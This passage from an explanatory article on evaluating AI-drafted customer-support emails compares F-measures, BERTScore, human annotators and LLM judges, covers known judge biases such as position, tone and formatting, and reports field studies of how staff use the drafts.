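Point also suggests using these scores to tune prompts automatically in future. That would take a single number, for which it recommends an F-measure that favors recall:

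$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, as in BERTScore's F1. Point prefers β = 3 or 5, because leaving out key information is worse for its customers than including something unnecessary. Suppose one draft covers three of five expected statements and adds nothing else (precision 1, recall 0.6), while another covers all five but has five extra statements (precision 0.5, recall 1). The first draft has the higher F1, at 0.75 against 0.67. With β = 3, the second scores higher, at 0.91 against 0.63.

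A company that worries about unauthorized promises should be careful with this weighting. A draft that covers all five statements and adds that next month's fee is waived scores 0.99 with β = 5. The formula also treats a wrong statement the same as a harmless extra one, since both only lower precision. It is safer to fail any reply with a wrong statement, have someone read any extra statements, and use the F-measure only to compare versions.

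For the double charge, the expected statements are that the company refunded $240 today, that the money arrives by Friday, and that the subscription stays active.

| Reply | Right | Wrong | Expected statements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| D, if the list allows account credit | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |

Shared words and BERTScore have trouble producing this order, but the check depends on the model labeling the statements correctly. Point reports that GPT-4.1 does this well if the prompt explains the company's vocabulary, for example that "estimate", "offer" and "investment" mean the same thing, but Point gives no error rate. A team can measure one by running the check on its labeled replies.

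### People or an LLM judge for tone and policy

A person or an LLM judge has to read the reply to decide whether a refusal sounds cold or whether an unusual case deserves an exception, and both kinds of reader make mistakes.

Wu and colleagues compared human annotators with a judge based on GPT-4o on summaries of 522 support cases, using an expert auditor's labels as the right answers. The annotators and the judge answered the same yes-or-no questions. Humans checked each summary three times, and the majority answer counted. Precision here appears to be the share of flagged summaries that the expert also faulted, and recall the share of the expert's faults that the evaluator found.

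| What was checked | Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue | LLM judge | 0.941 | 0.593 | 0.727 |
| | Annotators | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.642 |
| Agent's commitments | LLM judge | 0.389 | 0.583 | 0.467 |
| | Annotators | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Truthfulness | LLM judge | 0.410 | 0.727 | 0.525 |
| | Annotators | 0.333 | 0.456 | 0.385 |

The judge had a higher F1 than the annotators on all three and worked about 15 times as fast. But the figures for truthfulness imply that the expert faulted only about 22 summaries. The judge would have caught 16 of these with 23 false alarms, and the annotators 10 with 20, so its lead on truthfulness comes from about six summaries. The evidence also comes from one expert and from internal notes, not replies to customers.

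Both evaluators are about 93% accurate on truthfulness, but their F1 scores are 0.525 and 0.385. Accuracy is misleading here because few summaries were faulty, so an evaluator that approved everything would have been right about 95% of the time. For rare errors, the share of faults caught and the number of false alarms are more useful measures.

In the warranty test, an LLM judge's rankings of outputs agreed with people's more closely than BERTScore's did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.678 against 0.537. Sentence-embedding similarity had a tau of 0.607 and was slightly ahead of the judge on Spearman's rank correlation (0.733 against 0.724). Mo and colleagues read the 81 of 1,500 outputs that the judge had scored below 0.8 and found that many were false alarms, differing from the record only in wording or level of detail.

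An LLM judge can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge failed 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because a correct answer lacked detail, and passed only 3% of those that people rejected. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of an assistant that answers students' questions about policy, a GPT-5.4 judge was more lenient than human raters, giving an average correctness score of 1.44 on a scale of 0 to 2, compared with their 1.24. It agreed only weakly with them on individual answers, with a kappa of 0.14.

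The judge and people gave the same assistant's answers nearly identical average scores for sticking to the source documents (1.67 and 1.63), yet the kappa between them was only 0.40. Matching averages can hide a lot of disagreement about which replies are bad. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) shows that high correlation can hide disagreement too. Of the judges tested there, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but not all of them agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.80). A team can make the same comparison by measuring how often its two labelers agree with each other, then checking whether the judge agrees with them as often.

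### Biases in recent judges

Some well-known weaknesses of LLM judges have shrunk. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave judges pairs of answers, one of them known to be better, and then changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict. They counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For two models from 2024, the figures were 37 and 21.

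Tone still affects the verdicts. The 2026 judges often changed their choice when Lukassen and colleagues gave them a version of the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and adding an invented citation had a similar effect. All five also marked down the better answer when it contained padding. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear and some of the citations were implausible. The tests only compared pairs of answers, so a judge that grades one email at a time may behave differently.

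Formatting can also bias a model's judgments. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. For email, the easy solution is to convert every reply to plain text before passing it to the judge.

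In Soumik's test, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models favored padded answers, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter version. The newer judges in the other test all penalized padding, so a team can't assume which way its own judge leans. The team can check by adding a useless paragraph to 20 good replies and having the judge grade them again.

Standard remedies can make a judge less accurate. One is to judge each pair in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts differ. On ordinary comparisons, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. On a set of tricky pairs with one clearly better answer, it lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%, because ties replaced correct verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding was safer and helped Claude Sonnet 4 on both sets.

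Giving the judge a separate prompt for each criterion also seems to help. Azov and colleagues used one each for relevance, accuracy, grammar and how specific the reply was to the app. On just 28 reviews, their judge's overall score had a Kendall's tau of 0.39 with human scores, compared with 0.10 for a single broad prompt. Separate prompts may also make a warm tone less likely to raise the accuracy grade.

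Cost is rarely a reason to skip these tests. In Lukassen and colleagues' comparison, 1,000 judgments cost between $0.31 and $7.28 with the 2026 models. The same number cost $0.02 to $0.20 with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, but all eight that they tested were sensitive to the order of the answers and to tone.

### Combining a few human grades with many from a judge

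Teams often check an LLM judge against a small set of human grades and then rely on the judge alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes keeping the human grades in the final estimate and using the judge's grades to make that estimate more precise. The paper also cites evidence that agreement between experts and LLM judges varied from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathetic communication, so a judge that is reliable on one aspect may not be on another.

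In a simple version of the idea, suppose a judge grades 2,000 replies and faults 8% of them. People then grade a random 200 of those replies and fault 24 (12%), while the judge faulted 16 of the 200 (8%). The judge's rate is four percentage points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 8% + 4% = 12%.

Human grades alone would also give 12%, but with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. If the judge and the human graders disagreed on only 12 of the 200 replies, the combined estimate has a margin of about 3.5 points. People would have to grade about 335 replies to get the same precision without the judge. The gain shrinks as the judge disagrees with people more often.

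### BERTScore between versions of one system

By this point the team knows which replies are faulty, and BERTScore is well suited to showing where a new version of the drafting system has changed its replies. The comparison is fair if the emails, references and all settings stay the same, and if no reference began as a draft from either version.

Some scores will change by chance, because a language model can write a different reply to the same email each time. To measure this, the team can run the old version twice. Suppose the scores for 95% of 300 emails change by less than 0.02 between the two runs. If the new version were no different, about 15 scores should change by more than that. If 45 do, the team should read those 45 replies first, starting with the biggest drops.

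Changes in individual replies' scores matter more than the average, because a new version could improve 20 replies and spoil 20 others without changing the average. A large drop in a reply's score usually means that the reply has changed its subject, lost a paragraph or stopped early, all of which BERTScore detects fairly well.

Another option is to score the new draft using the old one as the reference. This shows only how much has changed, not which draft is better, but it needs no human reply, so it also works on new emails. A change from $240 to $420 would still barely affect the score, so the exact comparison of amounts should run on both drafts.

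BERTScore can miss a large improvement. Wu and colleagues scored successive versions of Airbnb's summarizer on 1,200 cases. The largest improvement in the project came from training on examples of good summaries, which raised completeness, as measured by an LLM judge, from 0.585 to 0.824. BERTScore F1 went from 0.5650 to 0.5647. The team had no reference summaries and used the whole conversation as the reference, which probably made the score less sensitive than it would be with a proper reference.

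### Testing a cut-off on labeled replies

A proposed passing score can be tested on the labeled replies. In an invented example, people have labeled 300 replies and found 60 faulty, and the proposed BERTScore cut-off passes 200 of the 300.

| | Acceptable | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Below the cut-off | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| All replies | 240 | 60 | 300 |

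Acceptable replies make up 80% of all replies and 85% of those that pass, so the cut-off separates good replies from bad ones to some extent. But 30 of the 60 faulty replies pass, and 70 of the 240 acceptable ones fail. Picking 200 replies at random would have let through 40 faulty ones on average, so the cut-off removed only ten more than chance would. The 67% pass rate is also a poor estimate of the 80% that people accepted.

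With only 60 faulty replies, the true share that the cut-off catches could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. The result will also look too good if the team tries many cut-offs on the same 300 replies and keeps the best. The team can avoid this by choosing the cut-off on half of the replies and testing it on the rest.

The cut-off should also be compared with simpler checks. Suppose 25 of the 60 faulty replies have a wrong amount, and a rule finds all 25 without a false alarm. That rule would catch 18 of the 30 faulty replies that pass the cut-off.

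| Check | Replies that pass | Faulty among them | Acceptable share | Acceptable replies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 60 | 80% | 0 |
| BERTScore cut-off | 200 | 30 | 85% | 70 |
| Rule for amounts | 275 | 35 | 87% | 0 |
| Both | 182 | 12 | 93% | 70 |

The rule alone gives a higher share of acceptable replies than the cut-off and rejects no good ones. Using both gives the highest share, but someone would have to read 118 rejected replies to find the 48 faulty ones. A real rule would raise some false alarms, as JPMorgan's extraction figures suggest.

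The cut-off can't be used to decide whether to send a reply to a new email, because nobody has written a reference reply for it yet. The rules can be used, since they need only the draft and the account record, and so can an LLM judge that has the policy.

### What happens when staff use the drafts

Test results don't measure whether drafts help the employees who answer the mail. The most direct evidence of that is what the employees do with the drafts. Kaur and colleagues sort each draft at JPMorgan by whether the employee sent all of it, used part of it, or discarded it.

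Partial use of a draft is the hardest to detect. An employee may turn a table from the draft into a sentence, or read the draft, look something up and then write a fuller answer. The system checks whether the draft's facts about transactions appear in the sent reply. It also groups similar replies for a person to label, which produced 30 types of reply. Automatic and human labels still disagreed. The program checked whether the draft had retrieved all the relevant information, while people judged how well it fitted what the client asked.

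In a test on 200 emails, staff used 67.5% of the drafts the system produced, but it didn't produce one for every email. It set aside 58 emails as outside its scope or lacking the necessary details, and failed on others, for example because a transaction was out of date. Depending on how one reads the paper's figures, they imply that staff used a draft for between 28% and 40% of the 200 emails. The system wrote its drafts by filling templates according to rules, so staff may use freely generated replies at a different rate.

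Usage is also an imperfect measure of quality. A busy employee may send a wrong draft without noticing, and some edits don't correct mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that some of the edits Airbnb's agents made to the automatic notes reflected personal preference, so they had a language model and people check the edits before using them for training.

Time saved is the other common measure, and Braun's study shows how easily it can mislead. The energy broker introduced a new email program that, among other automatic features, recognized an email's topic, set its priority and suggested a reply template, but didn't generate replies. After eight weeks of getting used to the program, staff worked for three periods of ten days each.

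| Period | Automatic features | Emails opened per day | Average time per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Off | 486 | 3 min 19 s |
| Second | On | 546 | 2 min 39 s |
| Third | Off | 677 | 2 min 25 s |

If the study had stopped after the second period, the features would have seemed to save 40 seconds per email. But handling time fell by another 14 seconds after the company switched them off. The number of emails rose throughout, and staff worked faster on busy days, which may explain much of the fall. Staff may also have become faster as they got used to the program. Braun found no clear evidence that the features affected handling time.

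In testing, the features had reported accuracies of 0.90 for topics and 0.85 for priorities. These figures seem to average the program's accuracy on each category separately, which gives credit for every wrong category it avoided. Judging by the overall recall, 75% of emails got the right topic and 79% got the right priority. In daily use, staff left about 86% of the topics and 85% of the priorities unchanged.

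The features may also have had little to improve, since more than half of the emails fell into the topic "other" and 54% of the replies used no template. Prioritizing urgent mail shortened the first response to high-priority emails from 293 to 260 minutes, but low-priority customers waited 491 minutes instead of 300. Still, in a survey of 19 employees, 59% wanted to keep the version with the features, and 11% preferred the new program without them. Braun measured neither customer satisfaction nor the quality of replies.

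A comparison group solves part of the problem. Airbnb introduced its automatic case notes at some sites and kept the old process at others. Wu and colleagues then compared how handling time changed in the two groups, so a busy month would have affected both. Time per case fell by 3% more with the new notes, and by up to 9% more for the most complex cases, while customer satisfaction stayed about the same. A team with a drafting tool could go further by offering drafts for a random half of incoming emails, then comparing handling times and how often customers in each half have to write again about the same problem.
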